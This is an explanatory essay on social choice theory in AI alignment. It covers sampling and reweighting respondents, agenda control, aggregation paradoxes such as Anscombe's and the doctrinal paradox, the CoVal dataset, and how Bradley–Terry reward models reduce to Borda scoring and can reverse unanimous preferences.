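No developer can ask every member about every possible prompt. *Representative Social Choice*, by Tianyi Qiu, models this limit. Each data point records one randomly drawn person's preference on one randomly drawn issue, with more important issues more likely to be drawn. A rule then uses these answers to choose a policy that covers every issue, including those that nobody in the sample was asked about. The policy must come from a limited set, such as the behaviours that a language model can learn.

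With two options per issue, a policy's score is the share of answers it agrees with. Qiu asks how far its score on the sample can differ from its score across the whole population and all issues. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the difference is at most *ε* for every available policy, provided that the number of person–issue pairs, *m*, satisfies

*m* ≥ (*c*/*ε*²) × *V* × (log *V* + log(1/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)).

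Here *c* is a constant and *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of policies is, defined as the largest number of issues on which the set includes every possible combination of answers. If a model could only give its own view on everything or set out both sides on everything, *V* would be 1. If a developer could set the model's behaviour separately on each of twenty issues, *V* would be 20, and the bound would require more than twenty times as many answers. Halving the permitted error requires at least four times as many answers.

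Flexibility matters because the rule picks whichever policy best fits the sample. Given enough policies to choose from, one will match the quirks of the particular people and issues sampled. A poll's ordinary margin of error does not account for this selection.

The bound also shows that majority voting, which chooses the policy that agrees with the most sampled answers, works reasonably well when each issue has two options. In the sample, the best policy for the population can look worse than it is by at most *ε*, and the chosen policy can look better than it is by at most *ε*, so the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 2*ε*. When each issue has more than two options, a similar guarantee holds for rules that score each policy by how well it matches the sampled rankings, but the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of issues and slightly faster than the number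 of options.

The theorem leaves *c* unspecified, so a developer can use it to work out how the required sample grows but not how many people to recruit. It also assumes that people and issues come from the right populations. When annotators write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did in 2022, the choice of annotators partly determines the issues. In PRISM, older participants discussed elections more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did.

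Kirk and colleagues tested how well a sample chooses for a larger group. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their census-matched samples, let each group choose its highest-rated model, and measured how well that model suited various populations. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that served the population worse. Among Americans, groups of 100 men also tended to choose worse for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone.

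However, groups of 100 White Americans appeared to choose at least as well for the population on average as mixed groups of the same size, while leaving non-White people worse off. A developer that judged its sample only by average welfare would see no problem with an all-White one. No model suited most people either. The most popular one among Americans was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, in comparisons of at most four models.

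### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Chance errors shrink as a sample grows. If 60% of a large population prefers A, ten randomly chosen people will produce a majority for B about 17% of the time, while a hundred will do so less than 2% of the time. But if recruitment favors some groups over others, recruiting more people in the same way does not correct the resulting bias.

Suppose fifty of the hundred members are often online and fifty rarely are. The developer recruits online and gets answers from nine in ten of the first group but one in ten of the second. Within each group, the people who respond have the same mix of views as those who don't.

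| | Often online | Rarely online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 for A, 30 for B | 40 for A, 10 for B | 60 for A, 40 for B |
| Respondents | 18 for A, 27 for B | 4 for A, 1 for B | 22 for A, 28 for B |
| Weight of each respondent | 5/9 | 5 | |
| Respondents after weighting | 10 for A, 15 for B | 20 for A, 5 for B | 30 for A, 20 for B |

Only 44% of the respondents favor A, although a majority of the members do. To correct this, the developer divides each group's share of the members by its share of the respondents. People who are often online make up 50% of the members and 90% of the respondents, so each of their answers gets a weight of 5/9. People who are rarely online make up 50% of the members and 10% of the respondents, so each of their answers gets a weight of 5. The weighted result is 60% for A, the same as among the members.

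The weighting makes the result depend heavily on five respondents, who now carry half the total weight. If one of the four of those five who chose A had chosen B, the weighted vote would be a tie. By a standard rule of thumb in survey statistics, the fifty weighted answers are only about as informative as eighteen equally weighted ones.

Reweighting also needs at least one respondent from every group, since weights can only adjust answers that someone gave. The developer must know each respondent's group, which rules out the method for datasets such as Anthropic's that do not link answers to annotators. The developer must also know each group's share of the members, which a census can supply for age or region but not for attitudes such as optimism about AI.

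A harder problem arises when the people who respond differ from others in their own group. Suppose that the five respondents who are rarely online are unusually keen on technology, and that only two of them choose A. The same weights then put A at 40%, even though the weighted sample has the right proportions of people who are often and rarely online. The data would not reveal the mistake. More categories would help only if they captured whatever made those five people willing to answer.

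The weights also depend on a decision about whose views count. If the developer had promised to reflect only the AI's users, and 90% of them were often online, with the same mix of views as in the table, the unweighted figure of 44% would have been correct. The same fifty answers would then favour B, and weighting them to match the wider population would have introduced an error.

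## Deciding what the members are asked

After choosing its respondents, a developer still has to decide which options to show them, in what order and in what form. Whoever makes these decisions is the agenda setter, and can affect the result without voting or miscounting votes.

In the majority cycle among the 34, 33 and 33 members, the order of the votes decides whether the AI gives its own view (A), sets out both sides (B) or declines (C). The option left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between A and B, for example, A wins it and then loses to C. An agenda setter who favours one option only has to hold it back until the second vote. Leaving an option off the ballot can also decide the result, since A wins without C, B wins without A, and C wins without B.

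Members who look ahead can change the outcome but can't remove the agenda setter's influence. When A meets B first, the 34 members who like A best can see that A would then lose to C, their least favourite. If they vote for B instead, B wins both rounds. But if everyone looks ahead, C wins under one of the other two orders and A wins under the other, so the winner still depends on the order.

The order matters only because there is a cycle. In the first example, with its 60 and 40 members, A beats both rivals and so wins in any order. B would still win if A were left off the list, so choosing the options is a more reliable way to influence the result than choosing their order. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, includes both techniques among the ways committee members may try to manipulate a decision.

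### How far an agenda can move the result

Many questions about an AI are matters of degree, such as how bluntly it speaks and how readily it offers opinions, so the agenda setter can propose any combination of settings. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that this can give the agenda setter almost complete control. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, state the theorem for voters who each have a favourite point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefer whichever option lies closer to it. If no point can survive a majority vote against every other, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

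In one example, three members each have a favourite combination of bluntness and opinion, both on scales from 0 to 10. Their favourites are (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8), and the AI starts near the middle, at (5, 4). The agenda setter then makes three proposals, each against the winner of the previous vote.

| Proposal | Distance from (2, 2) | Distance from (8, 2) | Distance from (5, 8) | Vote against the previous setting |
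|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4), the start | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| (5, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | Wins 2 to 1 |
| (0, 4) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 | Wins 2 to 1 |
| (10, 9) | 10.6 | 7.3 | 5.1 | Wins 2 to 1 |

After three majority votes, the AI is highly opinionated and as blunt as the scale allows, and all three members are worse off than they were before the votes.

Each proposal lies across the line joining two members' favourites from the current point, and is slightly closer to both favourites. No such proposal can beat a point only if that point lies on every median line, which is a line with no more than half of the favourites on either side. The three sides of this triangle are all median lines, and no point lies on all three. Larger groups almost never have such a point either. When the options lie on a single scale, Black's median voter result shows that the median member's favourite cannot be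 beaten.

McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). But complete control requires the agenda setter to know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, in any order and any distance apart. Voters must also pick the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead, even when they can barely tell the two apart.

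Feld and colleagues measured how far an agenda setter can move the outcome in practice. Their measure uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the example the radius is about 1.9, so each vote can move the AI's settings up to about 3.7 further out. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, so an agenda setter would need a long series of proposals that swing wildly from side to side to move the outcome far from the centre. Moving it towards the centre takes at most two votes.

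The agenda setter also loses most of this power if the last vote has to include the starting point, as parliamentary procedure normally requires. The members would then unanimously choose (5, 4) over (10, 9). A developer that revises a draft constitution in rounds, and asks each time only whether the new draft improves on the last, lacks this protection. The revisions could then lead to a draft that nobody wants, even if no one intends it.

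### Voting on rules one at a time

A constitution contains many rules, and the obvious way for a group to write one is to vote on each rule separately. In this example, five members vote on three rules.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Member 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
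| Result | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 |

Every rule passes, but members 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three rules. If all five members thought the rules equally important and then chose between this constitution and one with none of the rules, they would vote 3 to 2 against the rules they had just adopted. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976).

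Nine of the fifteen votes in the table are on the winning side, but members 4 and 5 cast six of them. The other three members each cast two of the six losing votes, so each loses more often than they win. For most members to lose on most rules, more than a quarter of all votes must be on the losing side. The paradox therefore can't occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends this condition to rules of unequal importance. Keeping only widely supported statements, as Huang and colleagues did for their public constitution, makes the paradox less likely but also removes the contested questions.

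Whether the result in the table is a problem depends on how much each member cares about each rule, which yes-or-no votes do not record. If members 1, 2 and 3 each care more about the one rule they support than about the other two together, all five members are happy with the constitution.

A compromise is always available, at least when members care equally about every rule. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, proved that some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents while departing from the majority's view on fewer than half of the rules. A member supports a package here if they agree with more than half of it. In the example, dropping rule 3 wins over members 1 and 2 and keeps members 4 and 5, so four of the five support the result, but member 3 gets nothing they voted for. Dropping rule 1 or rule 2 would work equally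 well for the group, so someone still has to choose who loses out. The guarantee also allows many departures from the majority's view in a long document. With 95 principles, the compromise might reverse the majority on as many as 47. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests adopting whichever compromise with majority support stays closest to the rule-by-rule result.

### Voting on principles or on verdicts

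Separate votes cause a different problem when the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. Suppose three members agree that an AI should help with a request if it is legitimate and the information is already public, and should otherwise refuse. They disagree about whether a particular request meets these two conditions.

| | Is the request legitimate? | Is the information public? | Should the AI help? |
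|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI helps if the members vote on the conditions, since both pass, but refuses if they vote on the verdict. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example with three conditions. The employees who own a company will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by 2 to 1, so a vote on the conditions would commit them to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

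The same issue arises when a developer chooses between a constitution and annotator comparisons. Members give conditions when they vote on a constitution's principles, but verdicts when they compare responses. The same members, answering honestly, could therefore end up with an AI that helps or one that refuses, depending on which method the developer uses.

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not remove the difficulty. They require a procedure to satisfy three conditions:

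- Universal domain: it works for any complete and logically consistent judgments that the members hold.
- Anonymity: it takes no account of who holds which judgment.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

When two or more people have to judge, as a group, two independent claims and whether both are true, no such procedure always yields group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

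The table contains the proof for three members. Two accept that the request is legitimate, two that the information is public, and two that the AI should not help. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three contradicts the members' agreed rule for when the AI should help. If the group accepts none, it must accept that the AI should help, which is the opposite of the third claim. Under the same rule, that implies that the request is legitimate and the information public, which the group has not accepted. The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding pairs of members, one who thinks both conditions hold and one who thinks neither does. In even groups, the procedure already fails when equal numbers favour helping and refusing.

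*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi 2018) traces the doctrinal paradox and majority cycles to a common cause. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if no member accepts both of two conflicting rules, separate majority votes cannot pass both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so a requirement linking three answers can fail for the group even though every member meets it. Such requirements are easy to write into a questionnaire by accident. For example, three members might know that an answer can't be brief, cover every viewpoint and give a source for every claim all at once, so each asks for a different two. Separate votes would then pass all three by 2 to 1.

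Asking more people doesn't necessarily prevent the paradox. Suppose 40% of the members think that both conditions hold, 25% that only the first does, 25% that only the second does and 10% that neither does. Then 65% accept each condition, but 60% reject at least one and so want the AI to refuse. A larger sample is more likely to reproduce this result. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, proved that under mild assumptions the worst-case chance of the paradox either is zero, shrinks as the group grows, or stays roughly constant, depending on how opinion is distributed. It is unclear how often the paradox happens in practice, partly because there is little data.

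A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. One option is to accept a claim only when a very large majority supports it and leave the rest undecided. List and Pettit report that, with *k* linked propositions, support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members guarantees consistency. This threshold is two thirds for three propositions but almost 99% for 95. Another option is to vote only on the conditions and derive the verdict from them, which gives up systematicity. Someone then has to decide which questions count as conditions, and members may disagree. A member who is certain that the AI should refuse might reasonably conclude that one of the conditions must be false.

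Unlike verdicts, principles apply to requests nobody has thought of yet. But a principle that passes easily can still lead to verdicts that most members reject, and the only way to find out is to ask members about some cases directly.

### Comparisons, rankings, ratings and free text

The form of a question limits what the answer can reveal. Choosing between two responses is quick, but the choice does not show how strongly the person feels or why. Ranking four responses yields six such comparisons, with the same limitations. Ratings can record strength of feeling, though one person's 8 may be another's 5. Free text lets people raise issues the developer overlooked, but someone has to interpret what they write, and the developer can't tell how many others would agree.

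*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these forms. It is the dataset from the study that OpenAI used to check its Model Spec, and it adds the reasons behind the participants' rankings. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts written to raise questions of value. After ranking the responses to a prompt, they rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating showed whether the model should do or avoid what the criterion described, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria.

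After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Because the criteria for a prompt often conflict, the researchers also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the participants' average ratings favoured both avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and including relevant Islamic context. For one about a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, they favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Rating criteria one at a time, like voting on rules one at a time, can produce a list that no response could satisfy.

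To test whether the criteria predict what people prefer, Hitzig and colleagues scored new responses to 140 of the prompts and asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank them. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching about 75% of its pairwise orderings. This is expected if people disagree, because no single score can agree with two people who rank the same pair in opposite orders. The short lists predicted about as well as the full ones. But every new response was either the earlier favourite or a rewrite of it, so the test covered a narrow range of responses.

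Hitzig and colleagues also scored five of OpenAI's own models. On the short lists, the models generally met about two of the four criteria, and those that reasoned before responding did better than their chat counterparts. An internal version that complied with harmful requests more often scored lowest. The scores measure agreement with these participants, and the researchers warn against treating them as a general measure of quality.

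The study's design also affected what the participants could express. They rated the criteria after reading four model-written responses, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have anchored their answers. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each of those has only one rating. The scoring method for the full lists gives such ratings considerable weight because it multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people rating it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that sixteen people rated at 5 on average. People presumably add criteria they care about, so high ratings are likely.

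### Checking the effect of the questions

Some of these effects are easy to detect. A developer can show the options in different orders to randomly chosen parts of the sample and compare the results. If the results differ, the order affected them. The comparison won't show which order was right, and in the 34, 33 and 33 example there is no right order.

Letting members add options reduces the developer's control over the list, provided that other members can judge the additions. Huang and colleagues let participants add statements for their constitution and judge each other's, while the CoVal participants could not respond to each other's criteria. However, organised participants can fill an open list with their own proposals.

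The developer can also ask members about an issue both as a principle and as a set of concrete cases. If most members accept the principle but reject what it implies in those cases, the developer can take the conflict back to them instead of settling it alone.

Finally, members can vote on the whole package against the AI's current behaviour and against alternatives they nominate. Such a vote would have caught the drift to (10, 9) and the three rules that most of the five members disliked as a package. But it can't establish that no better package exists. Ninety-five yes-or-no principles allow 2⁹⁵ different constitutions, and Baharav and colleagues proved that checking whether any package would beat the rule-by-rule result is computationally intractable in general.

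## Combining comparisons: the voting rule inside standard training

After the members have compared responses, the developer has to turn their choices into one set of scores. Standard RLHF does this with a statistical fit that, under ideal conditions, ranks responses exactly as Borda scoring does. In the first example, the AI could give its own view (A), set out both sides (B) or decline (C). Sixty members ranked these behaviours A, B, C and forty ranked them B, C, A. Training on their comparisons puts B first, although sixty of the hundred prefer A to B.

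### From the Bradley–Terry loss to Borda scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability

*σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising a loss in which each comparison contributes log(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))), an amount that shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

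Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and can give every response whatever score it likes. Let *p*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The average loss on this pair is then

−*p*(*y*, *z*) log *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − (1 − *p*(*y*, *z*)) log *σ*(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)).

Raising *r*(*y*) slightly changes this loss at the rate *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *p*(*y*, *z*), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero across all of *y*'s rivals, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by changing *r*(*y*). Each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.

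We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher *r*. If we count every response as tying with itself, we add a half to both its predicted total and its actual total. The predicted total for *y* is then the sum of *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over the same full list of responses *z* for every *y*, and each term grows with *r*(*y*). So one response has a higher total than another exactly when it has a higher *r*.

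*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated the result for RLHF. In practice, developers often add a small penalty on large scores, because the score of a response that wins every comparison would otherwise grow without limit. This penalty doesn't change the ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that the actual average win rate then equals the predicted one plus a fixed multiple of the score, and that sum still rises with the score.

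The hundred members' preferences give these figures, with A's score set to zero and no penalty:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives its own view | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: sets out both sides | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C: declines | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The fitted model matches each option's average win rate but gets the result of every pairwise comparison wrong. It predicts that 58% of members prefer B to A, when 40% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. More data would not help, since these are already the figures for unlimited data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences in an example where five people choose a favourite colour, and treats the result as a reason to look for another rule.

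### Borda scoring as a compromise

There is still a good case for B. Borda scoring counts steps in the members' rankings. The sixty members who prefer A each place it one step above B, while the forty who prefer B each place it two steps above A, so B wins by 80 steps to 60. Forty members rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scoring as favouring broad acceptability over narrower but deeper support, so that polarising responses move down the ranking. That is a reasonable goal for a product that has to give millions of people the same kind of answer.

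The rule has long been criticized for rewarding blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the training loss, not only because of deliberate safety tuning. That is plausible, though the two influences would be hard to separate in a finished model.

A bigger weakness is that steps in a ranking only crudely measure how much people care. The hundred members' two sets of ratings give the same rankings, yet average welfare is higher with B under the first set and with A under the second. If members simply pick the response they prefer, training selects B both times.

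### Clones and the mix of responses

B gets its second step over A only because C is on the list. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and training ranks A first. Voting theorists call options clones if no member ranks any other option between them. B and C are clones because the sixty put both below A and the forty put both above it. Every member also prefers B to C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, even though it gives the developer no new information about how members compare the two.

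The result depends on how often C appears, not only on whether it appears. If the developer picks both responses in each comparison at random from a pool, a response's Borda score is its average win rate against that pool. Against a response that gives its own view or sets out both sides, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, counting a response against its own kind as a tie. Against a response that declines, B's win rate is 40 points higher than A's. So B comes first if more than a fifth of the pool declines, and A does if less than a fifth declines. The members have no say in this proportion, which depends on what the language model happened to generate.

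Paraphrases can therefore change the winner. If the pool starts with one response of each kind, a third of the responses decline. Adding three rewordings of A that members like exactly as much as the original cuts that share to a sixth, and A overtakes B. Oddly, adding three rewordings of B instead would also make B lose to A. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings, and that a developer can merge exact copies much more easily than near-copies.

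Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit isn't robust to near-copies, and they proposed a weighted version that is. A response's weight is the probability that a point chosen at random from the space of possible responses is nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so responses in crowded regions get less weight than unusual ones. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. With this weighting, adding a close enough copy barely changes the scores of the existing responses, and the copy gets almost the same score as the original. The proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes.

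In the example, four wordings of A would share the weight that one used to have. If each of the three behaviours covers a third of the response space, B stays first however often someone rewords A. But the weighting doesn't treat C as a copy of B, because a refusal and a balanced summary are very different texts. The threshold of one fifth still applies, but now to the share of the space that refusals occupy. That share depends on how the developer represents responses as points and measures the distance between them, and it has no obvious connection to what the members want. The weighting is still worthwhile, because it stops the number of paraphrases in a dataset from accidentally affecting the result.

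The experimental support so far is slight. Procaccia and colleagues used answers to a single prompt, with language models standing in for the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's scores significantly more than the weighted fit's.

### Hidden context: disagreement treated as noise

The Bradley–Terry model is naturally read as describing people who share the same preferences but sometimes choose carelessly. If 60% of choices favour one response over another, the fitted model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether a hundred people share a weak preference, each picking that response 60% of the time, or have a lasting disagreement, with sixty always picking it and forty never picking it.

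Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences the annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. This includes, most obviously, the annotator's identity, but also the annotator's instructions, facts that the annotator could see but the model could not, and momentary lapses of judgement. Reward models almost never receive all of this information, so they have to average over what is missing, and the Borda result describes how they do so.

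Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on everybody's feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. If the reward model received the user's income along with the prompt, it could learn that the same response is good for some users and a waste of time for others.

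Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably estimate annotators' average reward from their comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators and two responses. Suppose each annotator chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If both assign the first response a reward 0.41 higher than the second's, they each choose it 60% of the time. If one assigns it a reward 10 higher and the other a reward 1.39 lower, they choose it almost 100% and 20% of the time, which also averages 60%. The average difference in reward is 0.41 in the first case and about 4.3 in the second.

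As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that a factor missing from the model's input is dividing the annotators. They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. It detected the conflict even though the two sets of judgements were mixed together and unlabelled. Scoring responses pessimistically wherever the range was wide also made the model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into complying with harmful requests. Caution is a sensible way to handle a conflict over safety. On a contested political question, the method can reveal that the members disagree, but somebody still has to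 decide what the AI should do.

### Taking a majority label first

A developer can use the same loss to fit scores to majority preferences by changing the data. The developer asks several people about each pair of responses, records only which response the majority preferred, and fits the scores to those labels. Every share in the table above then becomes 100% or 0%. A beats both other responses, B beats one and C beats none, so their average win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, and A ranks first.

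The proof for Borda scores applies unchanged to the new data. A response's average win rate is now the fraction of its rivals it beats by majority, and ranking responses by that fraction is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model trained this way ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, provided that each response can have its own score. The model also respects unanimous preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already take majority labels before fitting, usually on the assumption that the minority's answers are noise.

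Majority labels discard the size of each majority. All hundred members prefer B to C, but this counts for no more than the 60 to 40 vote for A over B, and a vote of 51 to 49 would count just as much. Cycles are also awkward. In the cycle among the 34, 33 and 33 members, each option beats one rival, so all three tie. Nor are clones harmless. If the developer adds a rewording of C that members like exactly as much as the original, B beats both versions of C and comes first alone. (Borda scoring with one response of each kind puts A first here, with average win rates of 0.505, 0.500 and 0.495.)

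Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, question whether a rule should follow majorities exactly. If two camps want different things, a majority rule has to switch from one camp's ranking to the other's as soon as the balance passes 50%. A developer might prefer scores that shift gradually with the size of each camp.

### When standard training does follow majorities

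Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why RLHF works so well even if it neglects majorities. Labelling is expensive, so developers usually get only one person's answer for each pair of responses. The recorded share preferring each response is then 100% or 0%, as it would be after a majority vote, and the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. Xiao and colleagues proved that if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, the fit ranks any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the full majority ranking if there is no cycle.

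The proof is correct, but "majority" here means the one person who labelled the pair. Suppose the developer asks a different randomly chosen member about each of the three pairs in the 60/40 example. B always beats C, while A wins each of its comparisons with probability 0.6. A therefore wins both and comes first 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of the time the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. The fit reflects the labels accurately in every case, but A, the favourite of most members, comes first less often than B.

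Asking one annotator to rank all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with four to nine responses at a time, raises A's chances to 60%. But this is a random dictatorship, since each prompt's ranking comes from whoever happened to receive it. A reward model also has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. If thousands of similar political questions each have one annotator, their combined labels will favour A over B about 60% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the questions will then again fit shares, and the Borda result probably describes its behaviour better than the single-label theorem does.

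So the theorem gives a weak explanation for RLHF's success. Agreement among annotators seems a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods have done well on tasks where annotators largely agree, and when nearly everybody prefers the same response, any sensible rule will choose it. The choice of rule matters on contested questions, and a chatbot's high average approval rating is very weak evidence of how it handles those.

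### How a unanimous preference can lose

When standard training can set each response's score independently, it never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers *y* to *z*, then anyone who prefers *z* to some third response also prefers *y* to it, so *y* has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it computes every score from the response's features using one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restriction can make the model prefer a response that every annotator likes less.

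Hollender and Kraiczy found a small example of the mechanism, with one annotator and three responses. In a version with simple numbers, each response has two features. Response P has the values (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values each response at half its first feature plus its second, so P is worth 0.5, R 0.05 and Q 0. The reward model is also a weighted sum of the two features, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

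| | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training gives the first feature a weight of almost 1 and the second a weight of about 0.06. This ranks Q above R, although the only annotator prefers R. Weights in the annotator's own proportions would rank all three responses correctly, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the trained weights. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the margins between correctly ranked responses grow. P differs greatly from Q and R on the first feature, so shifting weight to that feature widens two margins a lot and lowers the total loss, even though it reverses the small difference between Q and R.

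The limit on the weights is artificial, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. When the model scores one response above another, a larger gap increases the loss for annotators who prefer the lower-scored response, so the fit avoids very large weights. Ge and colleagues give an example with two camps of annotators and six responses in three nearly identical pairs. The camps disagree about almost everything but agree on how to rank one of these pairs. The weights that best balance their disagreements rank that pair in the opposite order. The result holds for a wide class of losses, including Bradley–Terry, even when the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking.

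Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. All of these proofs construct a set of responses for which training goes wrong, but they do not estimate how often that happens with real data.

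Complete agreement among many annotators is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem matters more when written principles replace annotators, as in constitutional AI. If a developer trains on two principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, one response is often better on both, and the reward model could still prefer the other.

Majority labels do not fix this. Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, every rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. There may be no set of weights that produces the majority ranking, so the rule has to go against some majority. The direction of a majority doesn't show whether it is unanimous, so the rule can't always avoid reversing the unanimous ones.

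They do prove that another rule works. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way. This ranking respects unanimous preferences, reproduces the majority ranking whenever the weights allow it, and puts first any response that is the top choice of more than half the annotators. A computer can find it efficiently, and the developer needs to know only which response in each pair the majority prefers and which preferences are unanimous. Estimating unanimity from a sample is risky, because a single dissenter outside the sample is enough to break it.

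Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. If the arrows point equally in all directions and have the same length, a reward that is a weighted sum of features agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about responses not in the data. The proof requires at least two annotators with different priorities. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can rescale the lengths easily, but covering all directions may require reweighting or new comparisons, and real systems have thousands of features. Even when both conditions hold, the reward can still contradict a majority preference.

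### Preference collapse

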